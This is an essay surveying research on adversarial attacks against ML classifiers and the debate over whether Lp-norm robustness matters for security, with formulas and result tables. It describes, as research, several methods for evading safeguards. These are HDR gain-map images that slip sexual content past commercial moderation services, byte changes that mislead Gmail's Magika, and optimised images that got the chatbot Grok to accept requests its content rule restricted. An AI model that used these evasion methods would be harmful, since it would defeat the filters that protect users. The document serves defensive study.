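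Some attacks don't exploit the classifier's weaknesses. Certain image files contain an ordinary picture plus a gain map, extra data that a high-dynamic-range screen uses to adjust the brightness of each part of the picture. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) combined a harmless ordinary picture with sexual content that appears only on such a screen. It tested this with 100 target images on moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Tencent, and none of the five detected any sexual content.

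The services made the same decisions as they did for the harmless picture alone, probably because their classifiers correctly labelled the picture they received, which was not the one people would see. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Xiao and others that created the same mismatch by exploiting the step that resizes an image before classification. Norm robustness would not help against either attack, since the model makes no mistake. Both attacks are laboratory demonstrations, and neither shows that criminals have used the method.

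### What practitioners' systems allow

The white-box attacks that researchers use to measure Lp robustness require the model's parameters. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who build AI systems how often an outsider could get those parameters. They ran the survey between April and July 2023, and about half of the respondents had models in production.

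In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.1% of respondents reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs, the conditions for a white-box attack. 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs, with or without access to the model. Grosse and colleagues conclude that evasion is possible in practice, but that researchers tend to make assumptions that are too generous to the attacker.

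They also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published black-box attacks need. Outsiders could make no queries in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in about 16%, and unlimited queries in about another 16%. Only 4.8% of respondents gave a limit between 100 and 1,000, yet 8 of the 11 attacks needed a number in that range. An attack that takes 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million, so the mismatch is smaller than these figures suggest. Adding up the higher categories gives about 24% of respondents whose systems allow more than 1,000 queries.

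These figures are self-reported and cover only the channels that practitioners know of, and about a fifth of the sample skipped the question on queries. Secrecy may also protect a model less than the figures suggest, because almost half of the respondents (48.1%) said they adapt a third party's model. If the original model is public, an attacker might be able to practise on it, as a close match for the deployed system, without accessing the system itself.

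elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* that gradient attacks are impractical in network security. This is because intrusion detectors run inside the network, where outsiders can neither inspect nor query them, and the features they use depend on one another, which limits what an attacker can change. They still used these attacks on roughly 2,200 model configurations as a deliberately harsh test. They offer no field data of their own to support the argument that the attacks are impractical.

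In a 2022 public discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why a company should put adversarial examples first when its detectors already miss many attacks that are more common. He also said that the expensive part of such an attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable signature, not the optimisation. If he is right, cheaper computing alone will not make optimised attacks popular.

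### Where small changes worked

Visual ad blocking, which Tramèr and colleagues studied, is still the best match for the standard rules, because visible damage costs the advertiser money. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because it concerns a system in daily use. It describes attacks on Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify an attachment's file type and decide which specialised malware scanner should examine it. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the file can go to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs. Writing malware that evades a good scanner is laborious, so attackers have reason to mislead the smaller network in front of it instead.

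Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran the same version at the time, so the researchers had full knowledge of the model. They took ten files from each of the 113 types it recognised, 1,130 in all, and used gradients to find changes that would mislead it. When the altered files did not have to work, changing five bytes in each was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them. For seven common formats, the researchers then made only changes that kept the file valid, and reached 90% with 13 bytes.

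With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. The test was favourable to the attack because they started with a file that popular antivirus products already missed. They also had to remove the file's usual extension, which might make a recipient less likely to open it, and get around Gmail's other file-type checks. The result shows that the whole attack can work, but not that it would work often.

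Attempts to defend the model are equally relevant to the argument about norm balls. Keeping a retrained model secret reduced the success rate of ten-byte attacks from 90% to 35%, but attackers regained most of the loss by practising on several stand-in models. Adversarial training protected the model only against attacks that changed no more bytes than were changed in training. Attacks that changed more soon succeeded almost every time, and training with more changed bytes made the model less accurate on ordinary files.

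Google eventually deployed a version that scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. Even a well-equipped attacker using stand-in models then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. An attacker who obtained the key or could query the live system often enough might still succeed.

Nasr and colleagues counted changed bytes, an L0 measure, to gauge the difficulty of the attack and compare defences. They did not treat the count as a limit on the attacker. A file with 1,000 altered bytes is as useful to an attacker as one with ten if it still does its damage.

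The study is evidence against the claim that real attackers have no use for gradients, since the researchers found a deployed system against which gradients were probably the easiest option. It also supports a separate claim, easily confused with the first, that real attackers do not have to stay inside a norm ball. In the Gmail attack, defences that held against small changes failed when the researchers made larger ones.

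More recent work has extended optimised attacks to commercial image services. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) took ten explicit pictures that two nudity detectors had flagged with average confidence above 98%, and got altered versions past both. The sample is small. Random noise had also worked on other commercial detectors in 2019, so the result doesn't show that an attacker would need optimisation.

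The same researchers altered images so that commercial models identified one public figure as another chosen by the attacker. They also exploited a content rule in the chatbot Grok that was stricter for pictures of women. After they optimised pictures of women to register as men, Grok accepted 81% of the requests. Optimisation has a clearer advantage in these attacks because noise or cropping can make a model miss something but will seldom steer it to one particular wrong answer.

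### What missing reports can show

None of these demonstrations is an attack by a criminal. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still knew of very few real gradient attacks on production systems. In 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy wrote that there was no concrete evidence of any against intrusion detectors, but they cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than new evidence.

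How much the silence proves depends on how likely an attack is to leave a public record. Suppose attackers carry out $N$ optimised attacks, and each has an independent probability $q$ of ending up in a report that identifies it correctly. The chance of no such report is

$$(1 - q)^N, \qquad q = q_{\mathrm{notice}} \times q_{\mathrm{identify}} \times q_{\mathrm{publish}} .$$

As an invented example, suppose victims notice half of the attacks, recognise 2% of those as adversarial examples and publish a tenth of what they recognise. Then $q$, the chance that an attack is publicly reported, is 0.001, and 1,000 attacks would produce no reports 37% of the time. If $q$ were 0.01, that chance would be about 0.004%, and the absence of reports would be good evidence that there had been fewer than 1,000 attacks.

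The middle factor is probably the smallest. If an attacker has invisibly altered a nude picture to get it past the filter, a moderator who finds it has no reason to think it is anything but one of the filter's many ordinary errors. But a picture covered in coloured triangles is obviously an attempt to evade the filter. The public record is therefore bound to contain more crude attacks than subtle ones, whatever the true proportions.

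Surveys haven't filled this gap. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate how likely they would be to notice an attack, from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, as guesses would, and the researchers discarded the question.

The case that optimised attacks are rare rests on more than the absence of reports. The phishing logs, the advertisers' pictures and Google's experience are direct evidence that attackers use crude methods, which take little effort and often succeed. An attacker who already gets through by blurring a logo has little reason to develop a better method.

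Attackers' current behaviour is weaker evidence of what they will do in future, because they adapt to the defences they face. Gilmer and colleagues note that email spammers used to misspell the words that filters looked for, until Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built a filter that could handle the misspellings. A spammer facing that filter needs another trick. If platforms learned to handle blurring, overlays and random noise equally well, optimised changes could become the easiest attack left, as they may already have been against Gmail. Attackers would then have a reason to compute gradients, but they would still have no reason to keep the change within a fixed $\varepsilon$.

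## The price of norm robustness in ordinary accuracy

An attacker without the skill or patience to compute gradients can submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. The attacker doesn't alter the inputs, so the size of the norm ball is irrelevant, and the attack can work on any model with a clean accuracy below 100%. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a model that is more robust to small changes may fail sooner under this attack.

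### The test set attack

Suppose a model mislabels a share $e$ of ordinary inputs, and the attacker picks $n$ of them independently at random. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1-e)^n, \qquad \text{which reaches 95\% at} \quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)} .$$

The attacker needs 59 tries at 5% error and only 19 at 15% error. Gilmer and colleagues cite 11 defence papers whose methods raised the error on ordinary test data. They conclude that these methods left the models more vulnerable to the test set attack than they would have been with no defence.

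How much this helps depends on the attacker. A spammer who will settle for any advertisement can keep trying new ones, but a pirate with one particular boxing match gets only one try, so for him the difference is between a 5% and a 15% chance of success. The relevant $e$ is also the error rate on the attacker's kind of input, which may be well above the average. For example, spam filter designers accept more missed spam because losing an important email is worse.

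Gilmer and colleagues used Not Hotdog, a popular phone app that classifies photographs by whether they contain a hot dog, as an example. They searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled the app and found a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The photographers presumably had no expertise in machine learning and no access to the model. But few of them would have posted pictures that the app got right, so we can't tell from the tweets how many tries it took to fool the app.

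### Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and colleagues write that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should, intuitively, only be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagrees in a subsection devoted to his view, writing that "in most cases, the volume of errors is not relevant." He thinks security depends more on how easily an attacker can find an error, whether the error works repeatedly, and whether other models share it, which would let the attacker develop the attack on one model and use it on another.

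His example is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. It produces one altered image for each original. Together these images have zero volume in the space of possible inputs, but most undefended models will very probably get any given one wrong. An attacker can therefore use the method to cause errors even if they are rare among possible inputs.

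An earlier result by Gilmer, Goodfellow and others seems to support the dissent. On an artificial high-dimensional dataset, they showed that an adversary could reliably find errors in a model with an error rate below $10^{-8}$. A test set attack on such a model would need about 300 million tries for a 95% chance of success. They also proved that, on this dataset, even a tiny error rate means most inputs have an error nearby, so greater L2 robustness would require a much lower error rate. Nobody had shown such a tight link for photographs, and most of the photograph defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed had not reduced the error rate significantly.

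The test set attack produces repeatable errors in the sense that, if the model always gives the same answer to the same image, an image that works once will work until the engineers change the model or block that file. But finding one such image doesn't help the attacker find another, whereas a gradient method can start from whatever image the attacker wants. Ordinary error therefore matters most for attackers who can choose any input and have little expertise. Against a skilled attacker with access to the model, Goodfellow's criteria are more informative.

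He thinks clean accuracy still matters. In his view, it is usually wrong to assume either that an attacker is always present or that one never is, so designers should choose a model based on the conditions they expect it to face.

### The break-even share of attacks

Suppose attackers are responsible for a share $q$ of inputs. Let $a_u$ and $a_d$ be the clean accuracies of an undefended and a defended model, and $b_u$ and $b_d$ their accuracies on attacked inputs. If all errors are equally bad, the two models are equally good when

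$$(1-q)\,a_u + q\,b_u = (1-q)\,a_d + q\,b_d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q^{*} = \frac{a_u - a_d}{(a_u - a_d) + (b_d - b_u)} .$$

The numerator is the clean accuracy that the defence gives up, and the second term in the denominator is the accuracy it gains under attack. Above $q^{*}$, the defended model makes fewer errors overall.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot of this kind for adversarial logit pairing, a defence proposed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). During training, the defence adds a penalty whenever the network gives an image and its attacked version different logits, which are the raw scores for each label. In the plot for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the break-even share is 7.1%, so a designer would have to believe that at least one input in fourteen came from an attacker to justify using the defence.

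That attacker also has to follow the threat model behind the plot, which caps the change to each pixel and limits the attack algorithm to ten steps. In their main white-box tests, Kannan and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255 and had the attacker aim for a particular wrong label. They reported that the defended model had 27.9% accuracy under attack and 72% clean accuracy, while an undefended model had 0.7% accuracy under attack. If the plot uses these figures, a break-even share of 7.1% implies that the defence lowered clean accuracy by only about 2 points.

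In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the models that Kannan and colleagues had released, using up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attacker obtained the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. Even if the undefended model got every attacked image wrong, the defense would gain only 0.6 points on attacked images for a loss of 2 on clean ones, which would raise the break-even share from 7.1% to about 78%. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the original results came from other, unreleased models, so the new attack doesn't strictly refute the original number, but it does show how much the break-even share depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it.

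### The accuracy loss in 2025 and 2026

The same formula gives the break-even shares for current models in the table below. Robust accuracy is measured at a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The break-even shares assume that every attack stays within the budget and succeeds against an undefended model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Random tries for a 95% chance of an error | Break-even share of attacks |
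|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 56 | – |
| CIFAR-10, top of the robustness leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% | 46 | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, average of 98 defended models | 87.49% | 53.44% | 23 | 12.0% |
| ImageNet, best undefended model | 91.0% | taken as 0% | 32 | – |
| ImageNet, a leading defended model | 78.80% | 62.12% | 13 | 16.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the best defended model's ordinary accuracy is only 1.1 points below the undefended network's 94.78%. The model's RobustBench entry dates from 2024 and was still the best in April 2026. But the comparison favours the defended model, which is a very large network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. An undefended network with the same size and training data might score higher than 94.78%.

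Bunzel checked for this bias by comparing defended models with undefended ones of the same or similar design, and still found a substantial loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, the gap between the strongest undefended model and a leading defended one is about 12 points. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes separate measurements on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where 11 of the defended models had clean accuracy between 69.6% and 79.1% and accuracy under AutoAttack between 38.8% and 53.6%.

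Engineers can also choose how much accuracy to give up. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes training on a mixture of unaltered images and images attacked with different perturbation budgets. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 94.19% accuracy on clean images and 69.40% at 4/255, but only 48.27% at 8/255. Doubling the weight on unaltered images raised clean accuracy to 94.56% and lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 46.63%. Both versions beat the 2018 model by Madry and colleagues on clean and robust accuracy, so robustness now requires giving up less accuracy than it did when the critique appeared. The loss in clean accuracy can now be about one point on CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten categories, but it is still large on ImageNet.

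### When attacks cost more than ordinary errors

The break-even share treats a successful attack as no worse than any other mistake. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the two kinds of error separate costs. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The two models have the same expected cost when

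$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z) .$$

On the left, every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. On the right, the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as ordinary ones, so attacking it gains nothing. Subtracting $c_n(1-p)(1-A)$ from both sides and collecting the attack terms leaves $c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n(1-p)\,z$. With $r = c_a/c_n$, the largest accuracy loss worth accepting is

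$$z^{*} = \frac{p\,r\,A}{1 - p + p\,r} .$$

When costs are equal, the tolerable loss of accuracy is $z^{*} = pA$, where $p$ is the share of predictions that are attacks and $A$ is the accuracy of the non-robust model. (This result is correct, although the simplified equation that Raff and colleagues print is missing a factor of $z$.) If the model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of predictions, the tolerable loss is 0.95 points, so a robust model would have to be at least 94.05% accurate. Because of this requirement and the extra cost of training, Raff and colleagues recommend that most companies not build a robust model.

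The recommendation depends heavily on $r$. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the tolerable loss of accuracy is about 48 points, and nearly any robust model would be worth having. Raff and colleagues call equal costs unrealistic. A borrower who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, or a court can compel repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved it to an uncooperative country, so they accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude.

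The assumption that the robust model stops every attack works in the other direction. Suppose it stops only a share $s$, treating those inputs like ordinary ones, and the rest always succeed. Then $pr$ becomes $prs$ in both places in the formula. The tolerable losses, again with 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, are:

| Share of attacks stopped, $s$ | Equal costs, $r=1$ | $r=10$ | $r=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
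| 100% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |
| 50% | 0.48 points | 4.6 points | 31.9 points |
| 10% | 0.10 points | 0.95 points | 8.7 points |
| 1% | 0.01 points | 0.10 points | 0.95 points |

If a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error, but a defence stops only one attack in a hundred, the two factors cancel out. The share of attacks stopped depends on the threat model. Phishers and underground advertisers mostly make large, crude changes, so a model that is robust only inside a norm ball might stop a small share of what they send. High stakes justify giving up some ordinary accuracy for robustness to the attacks that will actually occur, which may fall outside the norm ball.

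The equation may also understate how well the ordinary model performs. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of an image classifier succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. If a third of attacks succeed against the ordinary model and the robust model is still perfect in the sense above, the tolerable loss drops to about 0.28 points at equal costs and 14 points at $r=100$.

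One of their inferences looks wrong. They say that a robust model helps most when the standard model is least accurate, and that robustness is then futile because it would lower accuracy further. But in their own equation $z^{*}$ rises with $A$, because the standard model fails on every attacked input regardless of its accuracy, while the robust model does better on attacked inputs the more accurate it is.

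Training costs make robustness less attractive, but how much less again depends on $r$. Suppose a service makes 10 million predictions, pays 10 cents for each ordinary error and would lose half a percentage point of accuracy by switching to a robust model. The robust model would save \$4,500 in total at $r=1$ and about \$940,000 at $r=100$. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training. Kannan and colleagues give a much lower rule of thumb, that an attack of $k$ steps multiplies training time by about $k$, or tenfold for ten steps. Larger networks and extra data can raise the cost further.

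Raff and colleagues do want robust models for some users, including governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their products. They also make an exception for software that attackers can get a copy of and take apart. For example, researchers reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance, found strings that it associated with harmless programs, and inserted them into malicious files to get those files past it. Raff and colleagues saw few remedies other than a more robust model. They use "robust" broadly, for any model that an adversary can't easily subvert. Adding strings to a file need not be a small change, so the Cylance case supports robustness to that trick, but not norm robustness in particular.

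### Defences outside the model

Even when an attack causes large losses, a robust model may not be justified if the defender can stop the attack more cheaply elsewhere in the system. Raff and colleagues discuss a fraud in China in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get through a tax office's face recognition, and obtained \$77 million with false invoices. They suggest fingerprints, or registration in person followed by signing each invoice with a cryptographic key, which doesn't depend on a face. For a system that recognises speakers by voice, they suggest accepting calls only from the customer's registered telephone numbers.

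Extra sensors work on the same principle, because the attacker has to deceive all of them. Gilmer and colleagues note that people had already fooled the iPhone's face recognition, which uses more than one kind of image. A second sensor makes an attack harder, but one object might still fool both.

Account bans limit the number of tries, which makes ordinary accuracy more valuable. If every failed upload gets an account banned, an attacker loses 19 accounts on average before an upload gets past a filter with 5% error, and about 6 with 15% error. A defence that gave up those 10 points in exchange for norm robustness would therefore cut the number of accounts lost by anybody using the test set attack by more than two thirds. Bans do little against an attacker who can experiment on a private copy of the model and submit only the finished result. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining the model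 every few months so that such results go out of date, but an attack that works today can still do damage until the next retraining.

Confirmation prompts and human review can catch errors whatever their cause. A voice assistant can read a command back before it buys anything, and social networks can let users report pictures that the filter missed. But a prompt works only if somebody is present and paying attention. Human review is too slow for a self-driving car, and it does little good once the harm is irreversible, as when others copy a compromising photograph before a moderator removes it.

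Raff and colleagues also recommend random audits, in which people carefully relabel a sample of the model's predictions. An audit catches mistakes and also gives an upper bound on $p$. If 300 randomly chosen predictions include no attacks, the defender can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 1% of the total. That may be enough when costs are equal. At $r=100$, however, the top CIFAR-10 model in the earlier table would be worth using once attacks exceeded about 0.015% of inputs, and ruling out that share would take about 20,000 audited predictions. The auditors would also have to recognise the attacks, and the small changes that norm robustness is meant to stop are the hardest to recognise.

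## The reply that norm robustness is a minimum requirement

Researchers who build norm-robust models accept much of this criticism, but they dispute the premise that security does not require norm robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Madry, made this case in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences that appeared seven months after the critique. They call the Lp threat model "highly limited" and agree that robustness in it does not imply robustness against more realistic attackers. But they say it is "almost certainly the case" that a model without norm robustness will fail against realistic attackers too.

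Croce and colleagues also call norm robustness necessary but not sufficient. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes resistance to Lp attacks as "a minimal requirement" for using models safely where security is critical. If this view is right, a model with low robust accuracy is insecure, but high robust accuracy does little to show that a model is secure.

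### The proof

Let $y$ be the correct label of an input $x$, $B_\varepsilon(x)$ the norm ball around it, and $A(x)$ the attacker's action space. Suppose that the ball lies inside the action space:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) \subseteq A(x) .$$

A model that is robust over the action space gives the label $y$ to everything in $A(x)$. Every input in the ball belongs to $A(x)$, so the model gives the label $y$ throughout the ball as well:

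$$\big[\forall x' \in A(x): f(x') = y\big] \;\Longrightarrow\; \big[\forall x' \in B_\varepsilon(x): f(x') = y\big] .$$

If an attacker's action space contains the ball, any error in the ball is also an error in the action space. A model's average accuracy on the worst available change therefore cannot rise as more changes become available. The best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary network has 0.0%, so neither can do better than that against such an attacker.

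Whether the ball lies inside the action space depends on the attacker. An unconstrained attacker's action space contains every ball. The action space of a content-preserving attacker, or of a spammer who has to deliver an advertisement, contains the ball if $\varepsilon$ is small enough that the content always survives. But an attacker limited to indistinguishable changes can't use the visible ones in a larger ball, such as a grey haze over an MNIST digit, so a model could resist everything this attacker can do and still misread the hazy digit. The proof therefore works better for pirates and spammers than for attackers limited to indistinguishable changes, the case that the standard rules come closest to describing.

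Even when the inclusion holds, the proof is only about the labels a model gives to lists of numbers. To conclude that a real system is insecure, we also have to know that the label is wrong, that the attacker can find and produce the input, and that the error does harm.

### Label changes inside the ball

Croce and colleagues say that researchers choose their budgets so that the true label "should stay the same" throughout the ball. Mangal and colleagues break this into two assumptions. The first is that natural inputs with different labels are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, and they cite work by Yang and others who found that this holds on standard datasets. The second is that the true label stays constant within $\varepsilon$ of every natural input, which they consider feasible because of the first.

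In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt the second assumption. They trained the network that tops the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, ran AutoAttack on it at the usual budget of 8/255, and showed people images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer fitted their original label. In one case, people disagreed that a picture labelled "horse" still showed a horse.

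Both findings can be true because the altered image is artificial. A photograph of a horse may be far from every photograph of a dog, while an artificial image close to the horse photograph looks more like a dog. If all the doubtful images are among the 26.3% that the network gets wrong, more than a third of its recorded errors may not be errors. A model that always agreed with people would get a robust accuracy of only about 90%.

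Doubtful labels are mostly a problem for models that are already robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and others, who found that altered images fool people more easily when the attack targeted a robust network. Doubtful labels therefore explain little of the failure of an ordinary network that gets every altered image wrong. But they do mean that even a model with perfect judgement doesn't need norm robustness at 8/255 on every image.

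### Inputs that an attacker cannot produce

Carlini and colleagues point out that research on adversarial examples often implicitly assumes that the attacker can set the model's input features directly. Someone uploading a picture can choose every pixel, but the assumption is much less realistic for someone writing malware, because a malware detector usually sees a list of measurements taken from the program. Mangal and colleagues also concede that the Lp threat model is too strong in this respect, though too weak in others.

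Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out the difference formally. The problem space contains the real objects, such as programs, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers that the model receives. A function $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features $x = \varphi(z)$. An attacker who wants to change the features by $\delta$ has to find a change $T$ to the object that has this effect. In practice the result is often

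$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta ,$$

where $\eta$ stands for side effects. For example, adding a call to some function may also require adding its parameters and the libraries it depends on, and the detector may measure those too. Side effects can make the attack either easier or harder.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on the attacker. The attacker can use only certain transformations, and the altered object has to keep its function, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any processing before it reaches the model, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

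They then prove two theorems. An attack on the real object can exist only if there is an error somewhere among the feature changes that the constraints allow. Such an error is enough for an attack if the attacker can also bring about every one of those feature changes exactly, as with the pixels of an image. Without that ability, an error in the feature space may correspond to no working program. In set terms, if $A(z)$ contains all the objects that the attacker can build, the reply requires

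$$B_\varepsilon(x) \subseteq \varphi(A(z)) .$$

A malware detector can be secure against its attackers without being norm robust. Suppose it flags any app with three or more suspicious features, and attackers can add code but can't remove any without breaking the malware. Adding code never lowers the number of suspicious features, so a flagged app stays flagged. The detector still isn't robust even in an L0 ball of radius 1, because an app with exactly three suspicious features would escape if it lost one, but these attackers can't make that change.

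Researchers have built detectors of this kind, which they call monotonic because adding features can only raise the score. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds on this property. Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier version for Windows, by Incer and others, produced many false alarms and reduced the detection rate by an average of 13%. They also suggest that an attacker might evade such a detector by inserting a small piece of malicious code into a harmless app, instead of adding harmless code to a malicious one.

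Malware authors can still reach errors that matter. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) says that the gap between features and programs makes attacks on malware detectors much harder, but Pierazzi and colleagues automated one. They gave their attacker full knowledge of DREBIN, an Android malware detector, and of a hardened version designed so that evading it requires changing more features. Their program cut pieces of code out of harmless apps and inserted them into malicious ones, behind conditions that are always false, so the new code never ran.

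Every app the program managed to build evaded both detectors, excluding cases where the software crashed. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app. The hardened detector forced the attacker to change more features, but the finished apps still looked about as normal in size and complexity. Before any attack, the hardened detector also caught only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 5,330 for the original. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort by an Lp norm overestimates robustness.

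Physical objects face similar limits. Glasses meant to fool a face recogniser have to use colours that a printer can reproduce and keep working as the head turns. Someone standing in front of a camera therefore cannot produce most of the pixel patterns in a norm ball. A system can tolerate errors on those patterns as long as nobody can tamper with the image between the camera and the model.

### Finding the error and doing harm with it

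Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if the attack can find even one error anywhere in its ball. Carlini and colleagues give an example of how hard such an error can be to find by random testing. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. An attacker who can only guess has the same difficulty, but one who can compute gradients may find the error at once.

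The survey by Grosse and colleagues found that few outsiders have the access needed to compute gradients directly. Carlini and colleagues still want researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything except the key is public.

They do allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace and querying the system doesn't reveal it. Gmail scrambles a file's bytes with a key that is meant to be such a secret. The key makes the network's errors harder to find but doesn't eliminate them.

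An error also has to lead to harm, which human review, a confirmation prompt or another program that detects the attack can sometimes prevent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that Lorenz and others criticized AutoAttack for altering images so much that the changes are easy to detect. A system could therefore have a classifier with a robust accuracy of 0% and still reject most of AutoAttack's images before they did any damage. This would be weak protection against an attacker who adapted the attack to the detector.

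As Gilmer and colleagues note, some attackers don't need a labelling error at all, so the classifier's robustness matters little to them.

### Necessary for a model or for a system

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Suppose a designer wants a classifier that, without help from the rest of the system, correctly labels every content-preserving version of an image, regardless of who made it or what they knew. Norm robustness is then necessary within any ball small enough that the correct label stays the same throughout. This follows from the proof, so evidence about real attackers can't overturn it.

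A system can be secure without norm robustness. The monotonic detector is an example even when we consider the model alone, because its attackers cannot make the changes that would fool it. Secret keys, human review and extra sensors are further examples, to the extent that they work. Gilmer and colleagues are therefore right about systems, while Croce and colleagues are right about classifiers that have to handle every small change.

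Carlini and colleagues' claim that failure is "almost certain" falls between these two. It is a prediction that the conditions usually hold in practice, and it is much more convincing for some systems than for others. Low robust accuracy is strong evidence of a weakness in an ad blocker, because advertisers control the pixels and have the access and motive to exploit it. It is much weaker evidence of one in a cheque reader whose mistakes a teller can correct, or in a phone that a thief can fool only with a physical object.

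### Norm robustness as a basis for other kinds

Mangal and colleagues argue that Lp robustness would be worth pursuing even if it were only a starting point. They call it the "bedrock" for robustness to other changes, partly because researchers can reuse its methods. For example, rotated versions of an image do not form a norm ball in pixel space, but the angle of rotation is a single number. Limiting that angle to between −10 and 10 degrees gives a one-dimensional norm ball, and researchers can adapt methods developed for pixel changes to it.

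This is a good argument for the methods, but it doesn't show that a model trained to withstand pixel changes will also withstand rotations, because the two balls contain different images. For that stronger claim, Mangal and colleagues cite studies by Mao and others and by Lin and others, in which better Lp robustness went along with better robustness to other changes.

Studies of malware had already tested the stronger claim, with mostly discouraging results. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) trained a detector on altered feature lists and then attacked it with AIMED, a tool that alters real programs. The training had no noticeable effect, even with four times the budget. The training attacks changed either a few features or nearly all of them, while AIMED could produce programs that resembled ordinary ones.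 The training therefore did not cover the changes AIMED made.

*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) also found that training on feature-space attacks, with L2 distance as the measure of the attacker's effort, protected poorly against attacks on real programs. Retraining on real altered programs worked better, but only against some other attacks. For example, training on one attack on Smali code, a readable form of an Android app's instructions, helped the detector resist another attack on Smali code.

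The result most favourable to Mangal and colleagues comes from research on PDF malware. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) found that defences built on an L2 model of the attacker could fail against real attacks. The researchers then refined the defence using conserved features, which an attacker can hardly change without breaking the malware, and the new detector withstood several kinds of real attack. Norm-based training can thus help against attacks outside its own threat model, but here it also needed knowledge of what malware must contain.

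### What can be specified and certified

Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can define similarity of meaning precisely enough to prove anything about it. The same difficulty makes content-preserving changes hard to test. Using a second neural network to judge similarity doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker might fool both networks at once. An Lp distance can be calculated without judging what the inputs mean.

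This explains why people who want proofs use norm balls, but it doesn't make norm balls a good description of attackers. There are other precise options, such as limits on rotation or the rule that adding features never lowers a malware score. Mangal and colleagues are right that no formula covers every content-preserving change, but a formula may be able to describe the limits on a particular attacker.

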